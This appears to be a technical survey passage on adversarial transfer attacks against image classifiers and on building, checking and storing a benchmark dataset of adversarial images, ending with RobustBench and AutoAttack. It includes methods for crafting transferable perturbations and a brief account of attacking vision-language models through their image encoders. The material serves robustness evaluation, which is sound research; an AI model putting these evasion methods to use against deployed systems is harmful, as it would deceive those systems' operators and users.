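An attack can fool its source model almost every time and still transfer badly to other models. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a large benchmark of transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs at 16/255, usually with ResNet-50 as the source. After ten steps, I-FGSM, which is essentially PGD without the random start, fooled the source 99.6% of the time but the 12 other systems only 21.7% of the time on average. FGSM, its one-step version, fooled the source 49.2% of the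 time and the others 28.7%. The extra steps had fitted the images to details of ResNet-50 that other models don't share. A dataset maker who uses the source model's accuracy to decide when to stop an attack should also check accuracy on a few models that are not sources.

The benchmark sorts more than a hundred attacks into six categories. The last column below gives the average success rate against four transformers and five defences, none of which were sources for these attacks. MI-FGSM, a simple baseline that adds momentum from earlier steps to I-FGSM, averages 27.7% on the same nine systems.

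| Category | What the attack changes | Best method | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | how each step uses gradients | MEF | 69.7% |
| Input transformation | the copies of the picture used to compute gradients | OPS | 87.7% |
| Advanced objective | the loss, often to disrupt features inside the network | BFA | 61.7% |
| Generation-based | trains a network to produce the perturbations | LTP | 64.4% |
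| Model-related | the source model, or how gradients pass back through it | DRA | 82.2% |
| Ensemble-based | the number of source models | MBA | 63.0% |

Many of these methods try to avoid overfitting to the source model. MEF searches for a region where the loss stays high even if the image changes slightly. The target's loss surface may resemble the source's but be slightly displaced, so an image on a broad plateau is more likely than one on a narrow peak to keep a high loss on the target. Input transformations also reduce overfitting, by requiring one perturbation to work on many resized, shifted or mixed copies of the image. DRA retrains the source model before attacking it. DAmageNet's attention loss belongs to the advanced-objective category.

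Attacks from different categories can be combined, so the table is a poor guide to which category is best. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend comparing attacks within a category, and they found that published comparisons often used weak baselines. Some input-transformation papers compared their methods with gradient-based attacks, which are usually weaker. Several newer gradient-based attacks, including AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, did worse than the older VMI-FGSM under the same settings. Many recent attacks compute several gradients per step, and the team asks authors to report the added computation.

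The name of a source model can also be ambiguous. The torchvision library has updated its ResNet weights, and the new versions are more robust, so "ResNet-50" may refer to networks that behave quite differently under attack.

The benchmark's success rate is inflated because it counts pictures that the target model would have misclassified without an attack. Against the adversarially trained model, all but two of the untargeted attacks score between 38% and 51%, and even one-step FGSM scores 40.0%. Much of these scores probably comes from the model's ordinary errors.

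### Several source models at once

An ensemble attack looks for one perturbation that fools several source models together:

maximise Σₖ wₖ · Lₖ(z, y) over all pictures z within the budget

Here Lₖ is the loss of source model k, and the weights wₖ are usually equal. An attacker can instead average the models' scores or probabilities and then compute a single loss, which changes how hard the attack pushes on each model. Suppose source A still gives the correct class a probability of 50%, while the attack has reduced source B's to 1%. With averaged losses, the attack pushes about twice as hard on B's score for the correct class as on A's (0.99 against 0.5), although it has already fooled B. With averaged probabilities, it pushes about 25 times harder on A than on B. With averaged scores, it pushes equally on both.

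The baseline's average success on the nine other systems rose from 27.7% to 52.2% with four equally weighted convolutional networks as sources. Most of the gain came from undefended models and weaker defences. Success on the four transformers rose from 22.8% to 54.4%, but only from 40.6% to 43.4% on the adversarially trained model. Adding ordinary networks as sources therefore does little to make a dataset harder for robust models.

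Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that methods with adaptive weights or gradient corrections outperform equal weighting, but their measurements hardly support this. On the same nine systems, the four methods they cite average 52.6%, 51.7%, 51.4% and 43.2%, compared with 52.2% for equal weights. MBA, which reached 63.0%, instead samples many variants of the source network's weights, so the attack can't rely on one exact network.

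Attacking an ensemble of models produces less diverse images than attacking each model separately. Four separate attacks on a photograph give four images, each exploiting the weaknesses of its own source model, while an attack on the ensemble gives one image that exploits the weaknesses all four share. The deepfake results suggest that the separate images are worth having. A single AutoAttack image made against another detector fooled the target only 7.2% of the time on average, but for 91.9% of pictures, at least one of the versions made against the 59 other detectors fooled it.

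Some of that increase comes from having 59 tries, and some from using sources closely related to the target. When Mamede and colleagues excluded sources with the target's exact design or its complete training data, the figure fell to 29.7%. With the same exclusions, the figure for the Carlini–Wagner attack was 62.6%, compared with 19.5% for an average single source. However, the remaining sources could still share the target's pretraining, which had the largest effect for that attack. The team did not test an ensemble, so it isn't clear whether four separate images would beat four ensemble images.

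A dataset should first include images made against each source model separately, because they show which source models' weaknesses a target model shares. It can then add images made against an ensemble. ImageNet-Patch has only patches made against an ensemble of three networks, so users can't tell which of the three made a patch effective.

### Controls for genuine transfer

The usual test of transfer is an untargeted attack at 16/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that this test can overstate transfer, because a perturbation that large may damage a picture so much that many models fail without sharing any weakness. They used images from the NIPS 2017 contest, four ordinary classifiers (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B) and adversarially trained versions of the same designs.

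At 16/255, PGD images made on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the other three ordinary classifiers 6.2% of the time on average, and OPS images did so 71.9% of the time. But plain PGD on the robust Swin-B reached 78.5% against the ordinary classifiers, so changing the source model helped even more than using the best specialised attack. (That average includes the ordinary Swin-B, which has the same architecture as the source and failed on 95.6% of the images. Without it, the average is 72.8%.)

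Wang, Zheng and colleagues propose four controls.

| Control | What it is meant to rule out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small budget, 4/255 | failures caused by visible damage | the strongest attack, OPS, averaged 14.3% |
| Targeted attack at 16/255 | failures where any wrong label counts | the strongest attack, again OPS, averaged 11.7% |
| Clean-correct subset | errors that existed before the attack | applied throughout, with 500 images |
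| Same architecture, different training | transfer explained by architecture alone | 0.4–2.2% from ordinary to robust ResNet-50, 1.4–6.4% in the other direction |

With OPS on the ordinary ResNet-50 in both cases, the change of budget lowered the figure from 71.9% to 14.3%. The larger fall, from 78.5%, also reflects changes in the source model and the attack.

Even that fall doesn't show that the success at 16/255 came from visible damage, because a smaller budget also weakens genuine transfer. The PGD images made on the ordinary ResNet-50 were also allowed 16/255 but fooled the other models only 6.2% of the time, so perturbation size can't be the whole explanation. The small budget is still the better primary test because its images remain clearer to people.

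The targeted result depends on how many steps the attack runs. These attacks ran for ten steps, and some usually failed even on their own source model, where BFA produced the chosen label 27.0% of the time and AWT 13.6%. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, which gave targeted attacks 300 steps, an input-transformation attack called L2T produced the chosen label between 41.5% and 93.6% of the time on the four transformers. Targeted images can therefore transfer well at 16/255 if the attack runs for enough steps.

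The same-architecture control is the most informative for choosing source models. Sharing an architecture was not enough for images to transfer between models that were trained differently. Images made against the ordinary ResNet-50 almost never fooled the robust ResNet-50, although PGD run directly on the robust model succeeded 32.2% of the time.

### Robust source models

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained 36 architectures and concluded that such models make better sources than ordinary ones. Their transfer test used four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and a robust version. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks on 181 models. The table shows the targets' average loss of accuracy in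 each study, in percentage points. For Fenaux and colleagues, the robust source is the one with median robustness.

| Source and target | Awad and colleagues, ImageNet, 16/255 | Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet, 4/255 | Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary to ordinary | 45.4 | 33.2 | 71.4 |
| Robust to ordinary | 51.7 | 8.2 | 20.9 |
| Ordinary to robust | 16.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
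| Robust to robust | 51.2 | 4.2 | 9.0 |

Both studies found that robust targets are more vulnerable to images from robust sources. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern with PGD at 4/255. Images made on one robust classifier fooled the other robust ones 5.8% of the time. This rate is low, but even PGD run directly on those targets succeeded only 14.2% to 42.0% of the time. OPS did about as well as PGD, at 5.9%, which suggests that the transfer came more from similarities between the models than from the attack's design.

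Awad and colleagues explain this with maps of the pixels each network relies on most. On a photograph of an ostrich, a robust DenseNet121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feather texture and background. If robust models all depend on the same large parts of an object, a perturbation that disrupts those parts should affect many of them. This explanation is plausible, but a few example maps are weak evidence for it.

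Against ordinary targets, robust sources did slightly more damage than ordinary ones in the first study and far less in the second. Wang, Zheng and colleagues report mixed results. Their robust Swin-B was an excellent source against ordinary classifiers at 16/255. At 4/255, though, OPS images from the robust ResNet-50 fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 only 2.2% of the time. Those from the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three ordinary networks of other designs 14.3% of the time.

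The budget probably explains much of the disagreement. Changing the large features that a robust model relies on takes a larger perturbation, and 4/255 may not be enough. The strength of the adversarial training may matter too. Awad and colleagues trained against changes of only 2/255, so their robust models may have resembled ordinary models more than the public robust models used by Fenaux and colleagues did. Neither study varied these factors separately.

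Whether robust sources work better than ordinary ones against ordinary targets also depends on the architecture. In the first study, images from the ordinary EfficientNet-B0 reduced ordinary targets' accuracy to 22.8% on average, lower than images from three of the four robust sources did. For some closely related pairs, the ordinary version was the better source for an ordinary target. The ordinary DenseNet201, for example, had 8.5% accuracy on images from the ordinary DenseNet121 and 12.0% on images from the robust one. For the MobileNets, the robust version was the better source. The ordinary MobileNetV3-Large had 21.3% accuracy on images from the ordinary MobileNetV2 and 11.1% on images from the robust one.

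A dataset needs robust sources to test robust targets. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Fenaux and colleagues, the most damaging attack from a robust source lowered the accuracy of robust targets by 17.2 points, compared with 4.6 for the most damaging attack from ordinary sources. This may also be why the adversarially trained network with denoising layers did so well on DAmageNet, whose source was an ordinary VGG19. But the source doesn't have to be the most robust model available, since robustness had no consistent relationship with transfer among ten robust CIFAR-10 sources.

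### When a tested model is also a source model

If a dataset's source model is also one of the models under comparison, that model faces a white-box attack while the others face a transfer attack. The PGD success rates at 4/255 for two of the robust classifiers tested by Wang, Zheng and colleagues show how much this matters.

| Source model | Success on robust ViT-B | Success on robust Swin-B |
|---|---|---|
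| Robust ViT-B | 42.0% | 5.4% |
| Robust Swin-B | 13.6% | 32.4% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| Robust ConvNeXt-B | 7.4% | 5.0% |

A dataset made only on ViT-B would make Swin-B look far more robust, and the reverse would hold for a dataset made only on Swin-B. The last two rows give a fairer comparison because neither model was used to make the images. Swin-B is more robust in both, as it is in the white-box results (32.4% against 42.0%).

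The same bias affects averages. The transfer benchmark reports a mean over all 13 systems, including the sources. The equal-weight ensemble's mean is 66.8%, but four of the 13 are source models with success rates near 100%, and the mean over the other nine is 52.2%. The ensemble leads the single-source baseline by 28.5 points in the published means, but by 24.5 points on the nine systems that neither attack used as a source.

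Fenaux and colleagues avoided the problem by removing all their source models from the targets. Excluding only the results where a model is tested on images made against it is less satisfactory, because each target is then scored on images from a different set of sources. Targets that share a design or pretraining with a source model also need care. In one common case, a purifier is placed in front of a ResNet-50. If the images were made against that same ResNet-50, the target's classifier was a source model even though the complete system was not.

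### A grid of source models

The source models should cover six groups: convolutional networks, transformers and the image encoders of vision-language models, each with ordinary and robust training. With only one model per group, a tester could not separate the effect of the group from differences between individual models. In the study by Awad and colleagues, the accuracy of ordinary targets ranged from 22.8% to 40.2% depending on which of the four ordinary sources the images were made against. That 17.4-point range is much wider than the 6.3-point gap between the averages for ordinary and robust sources. Two models per group, with different pretraining where possible, would be a reasonable minimum.

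Image encoders need a slightly different attack. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, which the language model then uses. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked only the encoder, by maximising

‖v(z) − v(x)‖²

where v(x) is the embedding of the original picture and v(z) that of the altered one. On four open models, at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), the altered picture led to a description with a different meaning at least 93% of the time, as judged by another language model. The encoders hold only 1.6% to 18% of the models' parameters, so this is much cheaper than attacking the whole system. On one model an attack took about 100 seconds, while an attack through the full model had not succeeded after 20 minutes. These were white-box attacks, and the team left transfer between models for future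 work. For an encoder like CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, a dataset maker can also use the ordinary classification loss, by comparing the picture's embedding with the embeddings of the class names.

The dataset should include images made against both ordinary and robust encoders. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested question answering with four encoders of the same design, one ordinary CLIP encoder and three robust ones, and kept the rest of the system fixed. At a perturbation size of 4/255, images made against the ordinary encoder fooled the robust ones at most 0.6% of the time, while images made against one robust encoder fooled the other robust ones 6.0% to 11.8% of the time.

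Twelve source models, six attacks and 1,000 photographs give 72,000 images at each budget. If that is too many, the maker can test the attacks on several target models and drop those whose images rarely fool any model but their source. An attack that fails on ordinary targets may still be useful against robust ones.

Each attack and budget should have its own full table of results, with a row for each source model and a column for each target. The tables should include white-box results, clearly marked, because they show that the attack worked on its source. Mamede and colleagues released all their pairwise results along with 240,000 images. Each image file should also identify its source model and exact weights, as the model-parsing dataset does for its sources' properties. Anyone testing a new system can then leave out the images made on that system or its close relatives.

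## Assembling, checking and storing the dataset

This section illustrates the steps with a hypothetical dataset built from 1,000 photographs, six attack types, three budgets and five source models. Each combination of attack, budget and source model is a cell, so there are 6 × 3 × 5 = 90 cells and 90,000 adversarial images. An uncompressed colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes 150,528 bytes, one for each colour value, so the adversarial images take about 13.5 GB and the clean photographs another 0.15 GB.

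The six attack types are l-infinity noise, l2 noise, elastic shifts, colour changes, snow and patches, each at small, medium and large settings. The source models are ordinary and robust versions of ResNet-50 and Swin-B, plus one CLIP image encoder. A real dataset would need more source models, for the reasons in the previous section.

### Source photographs

The dataset's maker picks one photograph at random from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes before running any model on them. The photographs come from the validation set because most ImageNet models were trained on the training set.

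Keeping only photographs that the source models classify correctly would give a shared dataset too many easy pictures. A similar filter is reasonable in a study of attacks, such as *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, which used 100 ImageNet photographs that four classifiers all got right. Testers can later restrict a comparison to the clean-correct subset, meaning the photographs that every system under comparison classifies correctly before any attack, but they can't recover photographs that the maker threw away.

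The patch attack needs extra photographs for its search. As in ImageNet-Patch, these are separate from the test pictures, so the search can't fit the patches to the test set.

All resizing has to happen before the attack. Shrinking a picture averages neighbouring pixels, so if an attack raises one pixel by four levels and lowers the next by four, resizing can cancel both changes. The maker therefore crops and resizes each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, saves the result as the clean image, and attacks that saved image. Testers then feed the files to their models without further resizing. If a model needs another input size, its results should go in a separate table, because resizing slightly weakens the attack, as a purifier would.

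### Sampling error

The number of photographs limits how precisely the dataset can measure accuracy. If a system classifies a share p of n randomly chosen images correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin is largest when accuracy is 50%.

| Photographs | Margin at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 60 | ±12.7 points |
| 512 | ±4.3 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points |

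A tester with a slow purifier may be able to run only a few hundred images. With 60 images, a measured accuracy of 50% is consistent with a true accuracy of about 37% to 63%. A tester can compare two defences more precisely by giving both the same images.

Putting 90,000 into the formula gives a margin of 0.3 points, but this is too small because the 90 versions of one photograph are not independent. A model may misclassify most versions of a blurry photograph of an unusual dog but correctly classify most versions of a clear photograph of a school bus. The true margin for an average over all the cells lies between 0.3 and 3.1 points. A tester can estimate it by averaging the 90 results for each photograph and treating the 1,000 averages as the data.

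Even this margin covers only the choice of photographs. Five other source models might have given quite different results, and adding more photographs would not reduce that uncertainty.

### Recording failed attacks

The maker runs every attack on every photograph, including those the source model already gets wrong, and saves one image each time. Some of these images will not fool even their source model. Deleting them biases the dataset in several ways, though many makers would do so because a failed attack seems to test nothing.

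One problem is that each cell then contains different photographs. Suppose a target model classifies all 1,000 clean photographs correctly, and every image that fools it also fools the source model.

| Budget | Images that fool the source | Images that fool the target | Target's accuracy on all 1,000 | Target's accuracy on the successful images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 300 | 150 | 85% | 50% |
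| 8/255 | 900 | 360 | 64% | 60% |

The larger budget fools the target more than twice as often. But deleting the failures makes the smaller budget look more damaging, because its 300 remaining images come from the photographs that are easiest to attack. In practice, some of the deleted images would also have fooled the target, even though they failed on the source model.

Filtering also guarantees that the source model scores zero on the adversarial images generated against it. This was the case in the tests by Sarkar and colleagues, whose generator skips photographs that the source model already gets wrong and attacks each of the others until it succeeds or runs out of steps. To keep their comparisons fair, they stored the index of every photograph they used and tested the same photographs unaltered and with ordinary distortions.

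This kind of selection can change how models rank, as research on language models shows. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used each of 18 models in turn to filter easy questions out of four test sets. On one of these, where models judge whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and chance is about 33%. The scores were then so close that a few answers could change a model's rank, and the order depended heavily on which model had done the filtering. Models also did worse when they shared a pretrained base with the filtering model.

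Phang and colleagues also found that filtering kept too many questions on which human annotators disagreed. The same thing can happen with images. In the CIFAR-10 check by Bartoldson and colleagues, the 727 invalid images made up about 7% of the 10,000 test images but 28% of those that fooled the model. Keeping only the images that fooled the model would therefore nearly quadruple the share of invalid images.

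The maker should therefore keep all 90,000 images and record one of four outcomes for each:

- the source model was already wrong on the clean photograph
- the attack worked, and the saved file still fools the source model
- the attack worked, but the saved file no longer fools the source model
- the attack failed

If the attack program crashes, the record should include the failure and no image file should be saved. Some attack programs return the original picture when they fail, and an unlabelled clean picture among the adversarial ones would raise every system's robust accuracy.

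### Rounding to whole brightness levels

Attacks usually compute fractional brightness values, but an ordinary image file stores only whole numbers from 0 to 255. If an attack changes a value from 100 to 100.3, the file will contain 100.

This matters most for small l2 budgets on large pictures. If an attack spreads an l2 change of 0.5 evenly over n colour values, each value changes by 255 × 0.5/√n levels.

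| Picture | Colour values | Change per value | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 2.3 levels | 2 levels |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.33 levels | 0 |

Most of the change survives on the small picture, where its l2 length falls from 0.5 to about 0.43, but rounding erases it on the large one, so the saved file is identical to the clean photograph. Real attacks don't spread their changes evenly, so some of the change usually survives. If the same l2 change affected only one ninth of the values in the large picture, each of those values would move by almost a full level, and the change would survive rounding.

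Carlini and Wagner expected rounding pixel values to whole levels to "slightly degrade" their attack, and repaired any damage by changing one pixel value at a time until the image fooled the model again. The damage can be much worse for larger images. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* ran 20 published attack and verification tools with their default settings, then rechecked the images after converting their pixel values to whole levels. Fourteen tools lost some of their successes, and eight lost more than half. These are four of the ImageNet results.

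| Attack | Success before conversion | Success after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| BIM (another name for I-FGSM) | 100% | 100% |
| NES with PGD | 100% | 53% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini–Wagner, l2 | 100% | 10% |

The tools attacked different models, so the table doesn't rank the attacks. BIM lost nothing to rounding because it changes each value by whole levels. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner produce minimum-norm images, which lie just past the decision boundary, so rounding can push them back into the correct class, as *Walking on the Edge* (2019) explains. The paper also found that rounding makes almost no difference when the change is large, especially on small pictures. That may be why Carlini and Wagner, who report results on small handwritten digits, were less worried about rounding.

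The direction of rounding can also matter. In *DMS*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried several methods on CIFAR-100 images that a Carlini–Wagner attack had generated against an Inception-v3 network.

| Conversion to whole levels | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Nearest level | 24.1% |
| Always down | 88.6% |
| Always up | 87.8% |
| Up or down, whichever the gradient favours | 99.2% |

Rounding down probably does better than rounding to the nearest level because it enlarges some changes. A change of −0.1 becomes −1, while one of +0.1 becomes 0. On a 224-by-224 picture, if half the values had tiny negative changes, rounding down would lower 75,264 values by one level each, for an l2 change of about 1.08, more than twice a budget of 0.5. Following the gradient could move every value by almost a full level, for an l2 change of up to about 1.5. These methods can therefore keep an attack working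 by exceeding its budget.

Even rounding to the nearest level can push a change slightly over an l2 budget. At the usual ImageNet budget of 3.0, a change spread evenly over all values is 1.97 levels per value, which rounds to 2 and raises the l2 change to 3.04. An l-infinity budget of a whole number of levels, such as 8/255, is safe, because a change of at most eight levels can't round to more than eight. But a budget of 0.03 is 7.65 levels, so a full-strength change would round up to 8 and exceed it.

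For l-infinity noise, the simplest solution is to use budgets and step sizes that are whole numbers of pixel levels. Other attacks need rounding, and Maho and colleagues found that the best time to round depends on the attack. They round white-box attacks once at the end, but get better results from query-based attacks by rounding after every step.

The maker saves each adversarial image, reloads it, and runs two checks on the reloaded copy. The first is whether its distance from the clean image is within the budget. If it isn't, the maker reduces the change and repeats both checks. Calculating the distance requires a number type that allows negative values, because 100 − 104 comes out as 252 in unsigned 8-bit numbers. The second check is whether the source model still gets the image wrong. If the attack succeeds much less often after saving than before, it needs repair.

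### File formats

PNG is a sensible default because it compresses files without changing any pixel. JPEG discards some detail, which can include part of the perturbation.

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, found that JPEG compression often undid much of the damage from small one-step FGSM perturbations, but not from larger ones. Even high-quality JPEG compression can weaken an attack. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) tested compression on attacked images from CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset, and found that attack success fell most between no compression and JPEG at quality 100, the highest setting. Compression easily removed DeepFool's minimal changes. At low quality settings, the attack success rate rose again, partly because the compression itself caused classification errors.

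These are old results on simple attacks, and JPEG did little against DAmageNet's images. But saving a dataset as JPEG would still partly purify the images before testing. Undefended models would look more robust than they are, and a purifier based on JPEG compression would seem to add very little because the images had already been compressed that way.

ImageNet's photographs are JPEG files, and different programs can decode the same JPEG to slightly different pixel values. Opening each photograph once and saving its pixels as PNG is therefore safer than releasing the original JPEGs as the clean images.

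Formats such as TIFF and OpenEXR can store fractional values, which would avoid rounding. At four bytes per value, the dataset would grow to about 54 GB. The test would also be less realistic because, as Maho and colleagues point out, a real attacker submits an image and cannot access the fractional numbers inside the model.

For some attacks, a dataset's maker can release the data and code needed to generate the images instead of the finished images. Pintor and colleagues released their ten patches and the code that applies them. The patches take about 75 KB uncompressed, while the 50,000 finished images take 7.5 GB. The release has to include the random patch placements, or each user will test on slightly different images.

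### Checking that people still see the original class

People can check only a sample of the 90,000 images. The largest budgets carry the most risk, so the sample could take 50 images from each of the 30 cells at the largest budget. That gives 1,500 images, or 4,500 answers with three raters per image.

ImageNet has too many classes for raters to remember, and some differ only in ways an expert would notice. Raters can instead choose from a short list that includes the correct class, the source model's wrong answer and "unclear". They should have as much time as they want. Bartoldson and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which images made against ordinary networks fooled people only under time pressure, while images made against robust networks could fool them even without it. Images made against the two robust source models should therefore make up a larger share of the sample.

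A different group of raters should label the clean versions. If people also fail to recognise a bird in the clean photograph, the attack did not cause the mistake. The groups have to be separate because anyone who has seen the clean photograph already knows what the adversarial version shows.

Images from generative models need particular care, because there may be no original photograph to compare them with. *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (2023) asked 60 people to label 200 CIFAR-10 images and took the majority answer. For the generated images that had fooled the classifier, the majority label matched the intended class only 70% of the time. The other 30% may have shown something else, in which case the classifier was right not to choose the intended class.

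If raters find no invalid images among the 50 from one cell, the true share of invalid images in that cell could still be as high as about 6%. If they find several, the maker can check the whole cell or lower its budget. Invalid images should stay in the dataset with a label, so that testers can report accuracy with and without them.

### Metadata and the paired clean image

Every adversarial image needs a link to the exact clean image that the attack started from. Without that link, a tester can't measure the perturbation, identify which images the model classified correctly before the attack, or check how much a purifier lowers accuracy on clean images. Pairs also fit existing software, since *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), a library of attacks, included a mode for testing a model on clean images and their precomputed adversarial versions.

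The rest of the record can go in one table with a row per image.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Photograph | ImageNet file name, correct label, name of the clean file |
| Attack | type, library and version, loss, steps, restarts, random seed, target class if any |
| Budget | distance measure, permitted change, actual change in the saved file |
| Source model | architecture, exact weights, pretraining, ordinary or robust, input scaling |
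| Result | source model's answer on the clean image, before saving and after reloading; outcome |
| Human check | number of raters and their answers, if anyone checked the image |
| Release | split, dataset version, checksum |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If someone accidentally converts the files to JPEG or resizes them, the checksums no longer match. The record should include the input scaling because ImageNet models alone use at least three conventions, as *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* notes.

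### Splits

Some users will want to train or tune a purifier on part of the dataset, so the maker has to say which part. The first rule is to split by photograph, keeping all versions of a photograph in the same part. If one version of a dog picture is in the training part and another is in the test part, a purifier may recognise the dog from training. Yao and colleagues split their photographs this way.

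The test part also needs attacks and source models that the training part lacks, to show whether a purifier has only learned the traces of familiar ones. In the example, the maker might assign 600 photographs to development and 400 to testing, and hold out two attack types (elastic shifts and snow) and two source models (both versions of Swin-B).

| Part | Photographs | Attack types | Source models | Images |
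|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 600 | 4 familiar | 3 familiar | 21,600 |
| Test: only the photographs are new | 400 | 4 familiar | 3 familiar | 14,400 |
| Test: new source models | 400 | 4 familiar | 2 new | 9,600 |
| Test: new attacks | 400 | 2 new | 3 familiar | 7,200 |
| Test: new attacks and source models | 400 | 2 new | 2 new | 4,800 |

The other 32,400 images apply held-out attacks or source models to development photographs, and the maker leaves them out of both parts. If a purifier does well on the second row and badly on the fourth, it has probably learned the familiar attacks rather than a general way to clean images. With only 400 test photographs, the margin of error at 50% accuracy rises from 3.1 to 4.9 points, so a maker who expects people to train on the dataset should start with more photographs.

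The held-out groups must differ substantially from the training groups. Holding out l2 noise while training on l-infinity noise would be a weak test, because both are dense noise. The same applies to source models. Yao and colleagues attacked a small CIFAR-10 network and tested the images on variants of it. The original network scored 0%. A variant that differed only in how many weights they had removed after training scored 10.9%, one with a different activation function scored 50.1%, and one that differed in both of these and in filter size scored 66.3%. A pruned copy of a familiar source model therefore hardly counts as a new one. For the same reason, the example holds out both versions of Swin-B.

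### Public images, hidden tests and new versions

Once the test images are public, nobody can be sure that a developer has not used them. In the most extreme case, a "purifier" would store all 1,000 clean photographs, match each adversarial image to its original, and return that original. Its robust accuracy would equal the classifier's clean accuracy, but it would be useless on any other picture. A purifier trained on the test images can do this to a lesser degree, even if nobody intends it.

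Tuning a defence on the test set can inflate its score even if nobody trains on those images. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and reports the best score on 1,000 images. If the settings made independent errors, the best would score about 53% by luck. Settings of one purifier tend to fail on many of the same images, so the inflation would be smaller, but it would still grow with the number of settings tried.

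A hidden test set prevents developers from training on it directly and makes tuning to it much slower. The maker has to hide the images as well as the labels, because ImageNet's validation photographs and labels are already public and anyone could match the test images to them. The maker therefore has to run the submitted systems, preferably on new photographs. Slow purifiers take a lot of compute to run, and someone has to maintain the service for years. Developers can still learn from their scores, so the maker also has to limit the number of submissions.

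Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes, such as a wrong label or a cell that exceeds its budget. The maker can partly compensate by publishing the code, a sample of images from every cell, and the checksums of the hidden files. When the hidden set is retired and released, outsiders can use the checksums to verify whether anyone changed it.

The other option is to release new versions with fresh photographs, attacks and source models. This limits the damage from old leaks and keeps the dataset relevant to new designs, but a score of 60% on version 2 can't be compared directly with 60% on version 1. The maker should rerun several older systems on each new version to show how much of any change in scores comes from the dataset.

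Rauber and colleagues number their software releases so that users can tell whether results are still comparable, and datasets can use a similar system. Correcting a spelling mistake in the metadata would change version 1.0.0 to 1.0.1, and scores would stay comparable. Replacing a faulty cell would make it 1.1.0, because scores could change, and a new set of photographs would make it 2.0.0. Older versions should remain available, and published results should always give the version number. Without version numbers, datasets can be hard to tell apart, as with the two DAmageNets.

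## Public leaderboards and what they leave out

A stored dataset gives every system the same adversarial images. Most public leaderboards instead fix the original photographs and the attack, then run the attack separately on each model. Researchers set up these leaderboards because robust accuracies from different papers were hard to compare. Croce and colleagues point out that the earlier benchmark by Dong and colleagues sometimes reported a higher robust accuracy for a defence than the defence's own paper did. AttackBench later showed that even two implementations of the same attack can differ widely in strength.

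In the documentation for their RobustBench leaderboard, Croce and colleagues attack one adversarially trained network on 50 CIFAR-10 pictures, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The network still classifies 29 pictures (58%) correctly under PGD from a standard library, but only 26 (52%) under two stronger attacks combined. A paper could have reported either figure as the network's robust accuracy. Another network in the documentation had a reported accuracy of 58%, which RobustBench's standard attack reduces to 53.42%.

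Earlier attempts at a common test had other problems. Contests ended on a fixed date, so they could not include later defences. A site called RobustML relied entirely on outsiders to submit attacks on published defences, and too few did.

### What RobustBench fixes

| Part of the test | RobustBench's choice |
|---|---|
| Photographs | CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures; for ImageNet, a fixed random 5,000 from the validation set |
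| Budget | 8/255 (l-infinity) or 0.5 (l2) for CIFAR-10; 4/255 (l-infinity) for ImageNet |
| Attack | AutoAttack, run by the organisers |
| Model files | developers give the organisers the trained weights, and many of these are public in a "Model Zoo" |
| Reporting | clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack, lowest accuracy known under any attack, use of extra training data |

Other leaderboards cover CIFAR-100 and ordinary corruptions such as fog, which are applied without searching for the worst case. In the adversarial leaderboards, the attacker knows the whole model. On ImageNet, models may use different image sizes, but the perturbation budget is 4/255 for all of them.

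These rules make the results repeatable. When Croce and colleagues ran the test with four random seeds on each of four models, the standard deviation of robust accuracy was below 0.02 points. But the measured accuracy can still be too high, because every run may miss the same adversarial examples.

### AutoAttack's four parts

AutoAttack runs these attacks in order:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. This is PGD with a step size that adjusts automatically during the search.
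2. Auto-PGD with a loss called the difference of logits ratio.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.
4. Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses only the model's outputs.

The second loss deals with the scaling problem that Croce and Hein found in cross-entropy. It uses the ratio

(score of the correct class − highest score of any other class) / (highest score − third-highest score)

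and the attack tries to push this below zero, where the model's answer is wrong. If the correct class scores 9 and the next two score 6 and 3, the ratio is (9 − 6)/(9 − 3) = 0.5. Dividing every score by three gives 3, 2 and 1, and the ratio is still 0.5. A network therefore can't weaken this attack just by scaling its outputs.

Each attack runs only on the pictures that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks, which saves time on weak models. In the 50-picture example, the network classified 46 correctly before any attack. The first attack fooled it on 19 of those, and the second on one of the remaining 27. On a single GPU, the full test took 1.6 hours for a small ImageNet network and 15.1 hours for a very robust CIFAR-10 network.

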